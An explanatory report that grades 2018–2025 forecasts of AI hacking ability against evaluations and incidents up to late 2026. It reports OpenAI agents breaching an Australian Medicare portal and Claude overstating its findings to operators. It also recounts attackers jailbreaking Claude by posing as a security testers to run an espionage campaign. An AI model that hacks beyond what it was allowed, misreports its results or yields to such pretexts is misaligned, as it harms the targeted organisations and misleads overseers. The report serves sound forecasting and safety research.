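# How well did forecasts from 2018 to 2025 predict AI's ability to hack?

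## What counts as matching a skilled human attacker, and how can a forecast of it be scored?

Offensive cyber capability is the ability to find flaws in computer systems, exploit those flaws, and move through a network to a goal. It has long depended on scarce human skill. Between 2018 and 2025, researchers, forecasting platforms, governments and AI companies made many forecasts about when AI would have this ability, or how far AI would get by a given year. To compare those forecasts with events, we need to define "as good as a skilled human attacker" and decide how to mark a forecast right or wrong.

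There is no official definition of matching a skilled human attacker. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid consultation for US policymakers, found no widely accepted framework for evaluating AI's capabilities in cybersecurity. Any threshold is therefore a convention, and the work that human attackers do is a sensible basis for one.

### What an attacker does

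Most intrusions go through the same few stages. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) calls them survey, delivery, breach and affect. Security professionals more often speak of reconnaissance, initial access, movement through the network and the final goal. The account below follows the NCSC's *Common cyber attacks* (2016).

In reconnaissance, the attacker finds out what software the target runs, how its administrators have set it up, and who works there. Much of this information is public, such as staff profiles or an administrator's old question on a support forum, and the skill is in recognizing which details matter.

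Initial access means getting into a position to use a weakness, and then using it. The weakness, or vulnerability, may be a programming mistake, a legitimate feature that an attacker can misuse, or a human error such as a guessable password. Code that takes advantage of a software flaw is called an exploit, and a flaw that has no fix yet is called a zero-day. The gap between ordinary and skilled attackers is widest at this stage. Anyone can download what the NCSC calls commodity tools, which work against publicly known flaws, but a bespoke attack requires someone to discover a new flaw and write an exploit for it. Even capable attackers usually try commodity tools first, because many organisations neglect basic security.

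A single compromised laptop rarely holds what the attacker wants, so the attacker next takes over more accounts, ideally an administrator's, and uses them to reach other machines without setting off alerts. The attacker then carries out the goal, which might be copying documents, creating a payment or shutting down a service. More capable attackers also remove their traces before they leave.

"Skilled" can describe attackers of very different ability. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) sorts attackers into nation-states, criminals, terrorists, hacktivists, thrill seekers and insiders. Many thrill seekers can do little beyond running other people's tools, while nation-states have large teams and their own covert infrastructure. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, instead grades its hacking tasks by the human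 experience they require. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, an apprentice-level task requires less than a year of experience and an expert-level task typically requires more than ten. "Skilled human" most naturally means a working professional, whose ability is far above a thrill seeker's and some way below that of a state agency's whole team.

### Four thresholds

An AI system might match that professional in any of four settings:

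1. Contest tasks: solving self-contained hacking puzzles of professional difficulty.
2. Unknown flaws: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that nobody has yet reported, in software that people really use.
3. A simulated network: carrying out a whole multi-step attack on a practice network.
4. A real target: carrying out an operation against a live organisation.

Suppose someone forecast in 2022 that AI would "hack like a professional" within three years. If AI could solve hacking contest puzzles by the deadline but could not complete an attack on a simulated network, the forecaster and a critic could honestly disagree about whether the forecast came true, because "hack like a professional" could refer to either task.

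AI need not reach the thresholds on this list in order. An attacker may be able to break into a careless organisation with a widely available tool and persistence, without any unknown flaw, so AI could reach the real-target threshold before the unknown-flaws one. A system that is excellent at finding mistakes in source code may also still be poor at the long, messy stage of an intrusion between getting in and reaching the goal.

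### How researchers test for them

Contest tasks come from capture-the-flag (CTF) competitions, in which competitors prove success by retrieving a hidden piece of text, the flag. Many forecasts refer to *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 40 professional-level tasks from four such competitions. In one task, the AI must get past a login page protected by one-time passwords. The supplied files reveal an account's login details, and the password check contains a bug. The AI scores 1 if it submits the flag and 0 otherwise. *Cybench* measures a task's difficulty by the time the first human team took to solve it in the original competition, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. This is a demanding comparison because it sets the AI against the fastest team rather than a typical professional.

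CTF tasks mostly test one skill at a time, while a cyber range is a simulated network in which testers can watch a whole attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, a set of tests on a 2026 model from the AI company Anthropic, describes a range called "The Last Ones", which has 32 steps and which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. The range is easier to attack than a real company's network because nobody is defending it and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore declined to conclude from a success there that the model could attack a well-defended system.

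Pass rates on different tests are hard to compare, so researchers have looked for a common unit. The most influential is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, developed at the research non-profit METR. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. They timed skilled people on software tasks lasting from seconds to many hours, ran AI models on the same tasks, and fitted this curve to each model's results:

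P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task and h is the model's horizon. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and σ(0) = 0.5, so the model has a 50% chance of success when a task is as long as its horizon (t = h). The number β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms, the model has an 80% chance of success on tasks of length h divided by 4^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β = 1. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A model with a 50% horizon of 110 minutes would then have an 80% horizon of about 18 to 28 minutes, so a forecast that AI will do "two-hour tasks" is hard to interpret unless the forecaster gives the success rate.

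AISI applies the method to hacking. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the example that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, if the tasks are similar to those in the test and the model has a fixed limit on text. The doubling time is how long the best models' horizon takes to double.

Human time is an imperfect unit. It depends a good deal on the human. When Kwa and colleagues compared people on the same software fixes, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its cyber tasks and relied on expert estimates for the others. Some doublings of human time are also harder for AI than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems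 and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

A test result also depends on elicitation, meaning the tools, prompts, number of attempts and computing budget that testers give a model to bring out what it can do. This includes the token budget, the amount of text the model may read and write on a task (a token is a word or part of one). AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, joint work with the security company Irregular, found that about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. As an illustration, it describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. Better tools also raised one model's score on a set of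 AISI's cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. So two honest testers can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a forecast that doesn't specify the budget is compatible with either answer.

All these tests measure AI working alone, not uplift, which is how much better a person performs with AI help than without it. In a randomised trial by the research organisation RAND, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave 157 people hacking challenges and let half of them use AI chatbots. On the easiest chain of tasks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technically trained people, and the differences were mostly too small to rule out chance. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach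 of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to AI agents, with a person doing little more than restarting stuck processes. The agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour. The two kinds of test therefore gave very different results on the same challenges within months, though some of the difference comes from newer models, since the trial used those of 2025 and the retest those of April 2026.

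### Capability, use and harm

Forecasts about AI and hacking can cover capability (what AI can do), use (what attackers do with it), or harm (the damage that follows). The NCSC made a similar distinction for human attackers in 2016, saying that capability leads to a successful attack only where there is also a motive and an opening.

A single report can forecast all three. In May 2025 the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* judged fully automated advanced attacks unlikely (capability), thought it highly likely that skilled attackers would be using AI-enabled automation by 2027 (use), and expected AI to increase the volume and impact of intrusions (harm). The evidence for scoring these forecasts differs in quality. Testers can measure capability directly, but use is harder to measure because attackers hide it. Measuring harm requires estimating what the damage would have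 been without AI, while defenders are adopting AI as well. A forecaster could predict capability perfectly and still be badly wrong about harm, or correctly predict little harm for reasons unrelated to what AI could do.

### Scoring a forecast

A forecast that anyone can score has an event, a deadline and a probability. The question resolves when the event happens or the deadline arrives, whichever comes first. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, averaged over all the questions a forecaster answered. Lower scores are better, 0 is perfect, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

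Suppose two hypothetical forecasters, Ana and Ben, answer two questions. On whether an AI will complete a certain cyber range by the end of the year, Ana says 20% and Ben says 60%. The AI completes it, so Ana scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 and Ben scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. On whether an AI will win a certain hacking contest, Ana says 10% and Ben says 70%. It doesn't win, so Ana scores 0.01 and Ben scores 0.49. Both average 0.325, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to both questions. Squaring hides the direction of their errors. Without squaring, the average of probability minus outcome is −0.35 for Ana, who expected too little of AI, and +0.15 for Ben, who expected somewhat too much.

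Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but announces f, the score she should expect is (f − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when f equals p, so exaggerating or hedging worsens her expected score. The score on a single question can't show that someone is a bad forecaster, because events with a 20% chance happen one time in five.

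Published scores are not always directly comparable, because some use an older version of the formula that adds the squared error for "yes" to the squared error for "no". A 50–50 forecast then scores 0.5 instead of 0.25. *Compromising improves forecasting*, a study of forecasting errors, uses this older version.

Surveys often ask for a date instead of a probability. A median date of 2030 amounts to a 50% probability that the event will happen by 2030. The simplest measure of error is the number of years between the median date and the event.

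Many statements can't be scored. "AI will soon rival the best hackers" gives no deadline or test, so it can't be confirmed or refuted. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who is known for running forecasting tournaments, argues that such vagueness protects reputations. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) observes that nobody can assess the accuracy of pundits who give no conditions, time frame or likelihood. Even carefully written questions can become impossible to score. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* points out that the longer a question runs, the more likely it is that changes in the world will make it stop making sense. For instance, a benchmark may close before a bet on it is settled. Platforms may then cancel the question and leave its forecasts unscored.

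### Turning words into numbers

Governments usually publish probabilities as words such as "likely" or "unlikely", and rarely as numbers. *Verbal probabilities*, a study of how people read such phrases, notes that two readers often take the same phrase to mean very different numbers. British intelligence analysts therefore use a fixed table, the probability yardstick. The ranges below come from the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), and the midpoints and scores are calculated from those ranges.

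| Term | Range | Midpoint | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% | 2.5% | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Highly unlikely | about 10–20% | 15% | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Unlikely | about 25–35% | 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Realistic possibility | about 40% to below 50% | 45% | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Likely or probable | about 55–75% | 65% | 0.12 | 0.42 |
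| Highly likely | about 80–90% | 85% | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| Almost certain | about 95% to below 100% | 97.5% | 0.00 | 0.95 |

The ranges leave gaps, such as the one between 20% and 25%, to keep neighbouring terms distinct. "Realistic possibility" means less than an even chance, which a casual reader might not expect. The UK government prefers words because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data and a figure like 55% would look too precise. Analysts separately rate how sound the basis for a judgement is, as high, moderate or low confidence, and this rating does not change the probability. The table applies only to writers who have adopted it, so reading "likely" in a company's blog post as 55–75% is a guess.

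In 2025 the NCSC rated the "development" of advanced attacks that run from start to finish without a human as "unlikely to 2027". If "unlikely" is taken as 30%, the midpoint of its range, the forecast would score 0.49 if such attacks appeared in time and 0.09 if they did not. Using either end of the range changes those scores by at most 0.07. The event is harder to define than the probability. The NCSC does not specify whether "to 2027" includes the year 2027, whether a demonstration on an undefended practice network would count as "development", or how strong a target has to be before an attack on it is "advanced". Someone who accepts the practice network and someone who insists on a real, defended company could give the forecast scores that differ by 0.40, several times the difference that the vagueness of "unlikely" can make.

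## When did AI reach that level?

AI passed most of the four thresholds between late 2024 and December 2026. None has a single date, because a system usually succeeds once, under easy conditions or with help, well before it succeeds reliably. Each threshold therefore has an earliest and a latest defensible date. The earliest is when someone published a first success that a lenient judge could accept. The latest is when the published evidence became strong enough that a strict judge should accept it. Both are publication dates because a forecasting question can't resolve until the evidence is public. AI often had the ability weeks or months earlier.

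### What machines could do by 2018

The one famous result available to forecasters in 2018 came from the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the final, in August 2016, seven fully automatic systems attacked each other's software and repaired their own for more than eight hours. DARPA (2016) called it the first all-machine hacking tournament. The software was custom-made, so it was new to every system. Mayhem, a system from the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize.

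Mayhem then entered the human capture-the-flag contest at DEF CON, the hacking conference taking place alongside. DARPA's programme manager, Mike Walker, predicted that any finish except last "would be shocking". Mayhem finished last of 15 teams, with 72,047 points against 73,368 for the team just above it and 113,555 for the winners, according to the organisers, LegitBS (2016). It had been ahead of human teams at several points in the game.

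Mayhem, which had no language model, combined two older techniques, as ForAllSecure's chief executive explains in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018). Fuzzing feeds a program many varied inputs until one makes it crash, and symbolic execution works out mathematically which input would make the program follow a given path. In a separate study, Brumley's group ran Mayhem on 37,391 programs from Debian, a version of the Linux operating system. It found 13,875 new bugs and produced 250 exploits that would give an attacker control of a machine, at about $21 each.

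Those were unreported flaws in real software, so on a very literal reading a machine had passed the unknown-flaws threshold before any of the forecasts from 2018 onwards were made. But Brumley did not think machines had caught up with people. Mayhem could look only for the kinds of flaw its programmers had specified, while human hackers invent new kinds and can sense which part of a program deserves attention. His example of a top human hacker was someone known as Loki, who in 2016 broke into fully updated versions of three major web browsers within days. The sensible view in 2018 was that machines offered volume and precision, but people still had to do the hard, inventive work.

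### Contest tasks

The clearest dates come from AISI, which has run the same kind of graded hacking puzzles since 2023. AISI reports that no model could complete its expert-level tasks before April 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, averaged over five attempts per task, each with up to 50 million tokens.

April 2025 is a generous date for AI matching a professional, because it is based on a model solving one very hard puzzle. At the end of that year, according to AISI, models still completed apprentice-level tasks only about half of the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024.

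The 73% is a rough figure because it averages over few expert tasks. A 70-task version of the suite in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* has only eight, so a single task changes the score by about 12 percentage points. Other evidence also supports April 2026. AISI has six tasks that it estimates would take a human expert more than eight hours. It found that Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time. By then the tasks had become too easy to measure the best models properly.

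### Unknown flaws

In November 2024 Google announced that an AI agent called Big Sleep had found an exploitable memory error in SQLite, a database engine built into a vast number of phones and computer programs. Google's Project Zero security team and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, had built the agent. SQLite's developers fixed the error the day they heard of it, before it reached an official release. Google believed this was the first public example of an AI agent finding such a flaw in widely used software. Unlike the flaws Mayhem found, this one had been missed by fuzzing, and Google's researchers failed to rediscover it with 150 processor-hours of fuzzing.

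The researchers helped Big Sleep by giving it recent changes to the code and asking it to look for problems resembling ones that people had already fixed. Big Sleep made the program crash but did not write an attack that would take over a computer. It therefore met the "finding" half of the threshold but did not show whether it could meet the "exploiting" half.

The second half arrived with Mythos Preview. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that the model had found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system common on servers, and written a working exploit for it without human help after the initial request. In Anthropic's test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times, while an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had done so twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could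 secure their software first.

The developer reported these results itself and may have reasons to make its product sound formidable. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. This fits the history, because AI had been finding flaws since 2024 and the main skill it still lacked by early 2026 was turning a flaw into an attack.

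AI had reached the ordinary threshold by April 2026, though a stricter one would require success against fully hardened targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation from September 2026, found that OpenAI's new model could consistently find and exploit high-impact vulnerabilities across a range of targets, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. OpenAI's own "Critical" threshold is about as strict. A model reaches it by developing zero-day exploits for many hardened, critical real-world systems with no human involved, or by planning and carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets when told only the goal. Most working professionals could not do either, so a model that fails this test may still match a skilled attacker.

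### Simulated networks

Also in April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated network of about 20 machines. It completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. It failed to complete another range, "Cooling Tower", which is built around industrial control systems. AISI noted that the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the test revealed little about its ability to attack the industrial part.

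Anthropic then supplied a newer version of Mythos Preview. According to AISI, it completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, while GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Because Mythos Preview improved under the same name, a model's launch date doesn't reliably show when it gained a capability.

Both ranges begin after the attacker has got into the network, so they don't test a whole attack. They leave out initial access, the stage at which skilled attackers differ most from ordinary ones. AISI had also planted the weaknesses that the models were supposed to find. It concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

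Harder tests that spring and summer gave mixed results. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of open practice networks published in June, tests whether AI agents can break in from outside and then spread to several machines. The best systems completed a fair portion of the tasks, but they overlooked less obvious ways in, performed inconsistently from run to run, and fell for honeypots, decoy machines that defenders set up to catch intruders. In June 2026, someone with a strict standard could still reasonably have said that AI did not match a professional at this kind of attack.

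That became much harder to say on 1 December, when AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped to review the security design. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, with up-to-date controls on logins and internal traffic. Most importantly, AISI planted no route through it. The models started with a connection to the network but no login for the company's systems, and were told only to gain administrative control of the research section.

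| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | all 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI saw the models form hypotheses, design experiments to test them and build their own tools, none of which it had seen on its earlier ranges. In 2018, Brumley thought this sort of work set human hackers apart. Henry de Zoete, chief executive of AISI, which built the test, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

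AISI attached a long list of caveats, which Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, sets out. They do not all point the same way. Several made the attack easier:

- Automated protection was running on the machines, but no person or AI was watching for intruders and responding.
- AISI had switched off some of Windows' built-in protections for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest security updates.
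- A configuration mistake in a router gave the models an unintended foothold. They could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines.

The router mistake matters most for grading, because it removed much of the initial-access stage that Zero Energy was supposed to include. In other respects, the simulated company was probably a harder target than many real companies, because it had no employees to trick and no forgotten old machines, both of which real intruders exploit heavily. AISI had also disabled the safeguards that make the models refuse or block harmful requests. Safeguards affect what the public can do with the models, but disabling them for the test doesn't make the underlying ability less real.

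The absence of defenders matters more than it may seem, because being noisy doesn't put an attacker at a disadvantage when nobody is watching the network. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but 52% on evading detection, up from 51%. Stealth had barely improved, while nearly everything else had. A forecast about an undefended practice network had come true by April 2026, and one about a hardened network by December. A forecast that specified alert human defenders is still open.

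### Real targets

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had disrupted an espionage campaign in which its own model, Claude, did most of the hacking. It had detected the campaign in mid-September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, a tool that lets the model run commands on a computer, to target roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in for perhaps four to six important decisions per hacking campaign.

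People spent few hours on the operation, but their work was important. They picked the targets, built the system that directed the model, and got Claude to cooperate by pretending to be a security firm doing legitimate tests. They also approved the move from looking around to attacking, and decided which stolen data to take. They had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery. Most of the tools were standard and freely available. The 80–90% figure is Anthropic's own estimate, and outsiders have no good way to check it. Still, a generous judge could call this an AI operation against real targets, as one might credit a junior team with work that a manager approved at each stage.

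By contrast, the incidents of mid-2026 involved more autonomy but less clearly impressive targets. *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (Zorz, September 2026) reported that the Australian government had confirmed a breach by an OpenAI agent of the statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The research organisation Transluce revealed that OpenAI agents had also tried to hack other sites. The breach happened in June, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

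Another case was the exploitation of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI mentioned it in a statement published before GPT-6 Astra came out, and said Astra had played no part in it.

These cases show that an agent can break into a live organisation's systems, but a statistics portal may be much easier to breach than a bank, and a few intrusions are weak evidence of how often agents would succeed against a chosen target. There may also be many failures that nobody has counted. AISI reports both failed and successful attempts on its ranges, so results from a practice network can be better evidence of skill than a real break-in.

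Criminal use is even harder to interpret. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026), Microsoft linked a tool called CyberStrikeAI to an intrusion at an internet provider in which the attackers accessed subscriber records and compromised three servers within 13 minutes. But "AI-assisted" covers everything from an expert who saves some typing to a novice who leaves the work to the software, so the case is good evidence that attackers use AI but weak evidence of what AI can do alone.

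No public case up to 5 December 2026 meets a strict standard, which would require an AI to run the whole operation against a well-defended organisation. We therefore can't set a latest date for when AI reached that level against real targets. Such a case may already have happened without being detected or disclosed.

### The dates to grade against

The choice between the two dates can decide whether a forecast with a deadline in 2025 or 2026 was right. It hardly matters for a forecast that put the event in the 2030s, at least for the thresholds that AI has passed. If a forecaster specified a test, that test takes priority over the general dates below.

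| Threshold | Earliest defensible date | Latest defensible date |
|---|---|---|
| Contest tasks | April 2025: models begin to solve AISI's expert-level tasks | April 2026: Mythos Preview succeeds on 73% of attempts at them |
| Unknown flaws | November 2024: Google announces Big Sleep's discovery in SQLite | April 2026: Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview finds and exploits unknown flaws by itself |
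| A simulated network | April 2026: Mythos Preview completes The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts | December 2026: two models solve Zero Energy in every completed run, with no active defenders |
| A real target | November 2025: Anthropic reports an espionage campaign run mostly by AI, with humans making the main decisions | Open on 5 December 2026: no public case of AI alone completing an operation against a well-defended organisation |

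## What did expert surveys and expert reports predict?

Experts made forecasts about AI and hacking in surveys and reports. In the surveys, AI researchers predicted when AI would be able to do each task on a fixed list. Their answers are easy to grade but cover only what the organisers asked about. In the reports, small groups of specialists described the attacks they expected. The reports discuss hacking in far more detail than the surveys but give far fewer dates.

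### A gap in the surveys

The best-known surveys are the ones Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts led in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey, which was sent to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The 352 who replied estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry, writing a bestselling novel and winning the World Series of Poker. None of the milestones concerned hacking, software flaws or any other part of computer security. The 2022 survey, with 738 respondents, repeated the 32 questions, so it also had none on computer security.

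These surveys contain no forecast of offensive cyber capability until late 2023. The omission is understandable in 2016, because the survey closed in June, before the Cyber Grand Challenge final in August. In 2022 the organisers had a good reason to keep the old list, since identical questions let them measure how opinion had changed. But the surveys don't show whether AI researchers in those years expected AI to become capable of hacking.

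The milestone closest to hacking was writing short, readable Python code for simple algorithms, such as sorting a list. This is still far from hacking, but an AI that can't write a sorting program is unlikely to write an exploit. In 2016, Grace and colleagues' combined estimate was that AI would reach this milestone in 8.2 years, or 2024. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay grading the first two rounds, Alexander instead uses a median answer of 2026. He judges that AI reached the milestone in 2021.

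The 2022 respondents did worse. Their median forecast for the same task was 2025, but AI could already do it. To check whether a question about an old achievement had simply confused them, Alexander looks at five milestones that ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey closed. The median forecasts for those were between four and ten years. Many respondents were apparently not following progress outside their own specialities. Few AI researchers specialise in breaking into computers, so we should expect their forecasts about security to be even less reliable.

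### The one question about security flaws

The 2023 round was the first to include a security task. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 researchers took part that October and that the list grew to 39 tasks. One new task was to find and fix a vulnerability in open-source software with more than 100,000 users. The AI would get a one-sentence description of the task and no further human help.

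Each respondent saw only four tasks, so about 250 people answered this question. Half gave the years by which they thought the task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The organisers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The median forecast is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

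Respondents gave AI even odds of patching a security flaw by 2033 at the latest, and probably not much earlier. In the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues chart the milestones from soonest to latest, and the security task comes last of the 33 that had even odds within ten years. Respondents expected AI to build a payment website and fine-tune a language model by 2028, and to write a bestselling novel before it could patch a security flaw.

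Whether this forecast was right depends on the meaning of "feasible". A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it in less than a year, whether or not the laboratory chose to try. A task could therefore be feasible well before anyone demonstrated it. An earlier survey of machine-learning researchers, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), asked when AI would have "achieved and made public" each milestone, which is much easier for an outsider to check.

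The first good evidence comes from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and repair software flaws. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) reports that systems from the contest found and patched zero-days in real software. It seems fair to count these purpose-built systems, because the survey asked what a rich laboratory could build within a year. A strict judge might disagree, because the systems needed much more than a one-sentence description.

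Later evidence is more impressive but fits the question less neatly:

- According to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), an agent from the security company Aisle found three flaws in OpenSSL, a very widely used encryption library. This shows that AI could find the flaws, but not that it could patch them.
- In OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, researchers use AI models to find and fix flaws in projects such as cURL and Python. People validate the flaws and help to refine the patches, so this doesn't meet the "no further human help" condition.
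- Mythos Preview's FreeBSD exploit followed in April 2026. Repairing a flaw is often easier than exploiting it, so by then it is hard to argue that the task was still infeasible.

A reasonable range is therefore 2025 to April 2026. The respondents expected to wait about ten years, and the wait was under three.

The wording of the question probably explains only part of the error. People who answer with probabilities for fixed dates tend to give later forecasts. When the same survey asked about AI that outperforms humans at every task, the median was 34 years for people who answered this way, 17 for the others, and 24 for both groups combined. If answers to the security question split in the same proportion, the half that gave earlier forecasts would have said 2030 or 2031, which is still at least four years late.

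In AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey's methods, Grace writes that there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable and recommends treating them as rough estimates. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) also reports that 73% of respondents had substantial or extreme concern about AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools. However, that question used engineered viruses as its example and asked only for a level of concern, so the answers include no predicted date to check.

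More recent expert forecasts were also too cautious, though they were about ordinary coding rather than hacking. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% on a hard coding benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute concluded from results published soon afterwards that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

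### Expert reports from 2018 to 2022

In February 2018, Brundage, Avin and colleagues published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which grew out of a workshop in Oxford. The report covered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, or by early 2023. They expected AI to remove the trade-off between attacks that were cheap and widespread and attacks that were carefully tailored, since attackers had rarely managed both at once. In one of their scenarios, AI learned from past vulnerabilities to find new ones and write exploits faster.

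This scenario was a good description of what eventually happened. In 2024, Google's Big Sleep found a flaw in SQLite by looking for problems similar to ones that people had already fixed. But "plausible within five years" is not a probability. If we read the scenario as a prediction for early 2023, it was about two to three years too early.

In 2020 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published *Automating Cyber Attacks* by Buchanan and colleagues. The report examined what machine learning would add, at each stage of an attack, to the automation that attackers already had. It often concluded that machine learning would not add much yet, because existing tools were powerful enough for many attackers. It described automatic discovery of vulnerabilities as an attractive but uncertain use of machine learning.

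Buchanan and colleagues gave no date by which this would change, so their forecast can't be scored. Their point about existing tools has held up well. The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 relied mostly on standard tools, and AI made it possible to run them with very little human labour.

In December 2022, the Finnish security company WithSecure, the transport and communications agency Traficom and the National Emergency Supply Agency published *The security threat of AI-enabled cyberattacks*, the report whose predictions are easiest to check. The report predicted that within two years, impersonation, social engineering (tricking people into helping an attacker) and the identification of targets would become more common and more sophisticated. It also predicted that within five years, attackers were likely to develop AI that could autonomously find vulnerabilities,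 plan and carry out campaigns, and evade defences.

The two-year forecast looks right, although the evidence is loose. Guo and colleagues cite studies in which social engineering rose by 135% and voice phishing by 260% after people began using ChatGPT. The figures don't show how much of the increase AI caused. They also concern use and harm, so they don't help date any of the four capability thresholds.

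The five-year forecast runs to December 2027 and has several parts. AI had learned to find and exploit unknown flaws by April 2026, well over a year before the deadline. Claude did most of the work in a real campaign in 2025, but people approved the important steps. The prediction about evasion has held up least well, since GPT-6 Astra was still unreliable at it in Irregular's tests. The forecast was also that attackers would "develop" this AI, but in the 2025 campaign they misused a commercial model. A strict judge could still mark the whole forecast wrong at the end of 2027 if no autonomous campaign is publicly known by then.

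| Forecast | Date given | Threshold | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2016 and 2022: simple Python code | 2024 to 2026 | None of the four | 3 to 5 years too late |
| AI researchers, 2023: find and patch a security flaw | About 2033 | Unknown flaws, finding only | About 7 to 8 years too late |
| Brundage and colleagues, 2018: AI speeds up finding and exploiting flaws | Plausible by early 2023 | Unknown flaws | No probability to score; 2 to 3 years too early if read as a prediction |
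| WithSecure and Traficom, 2022: AI finds flaws autonomously | Likely by December 2027 | Unknown flaws, finding only | Right, and early enough to be useful |
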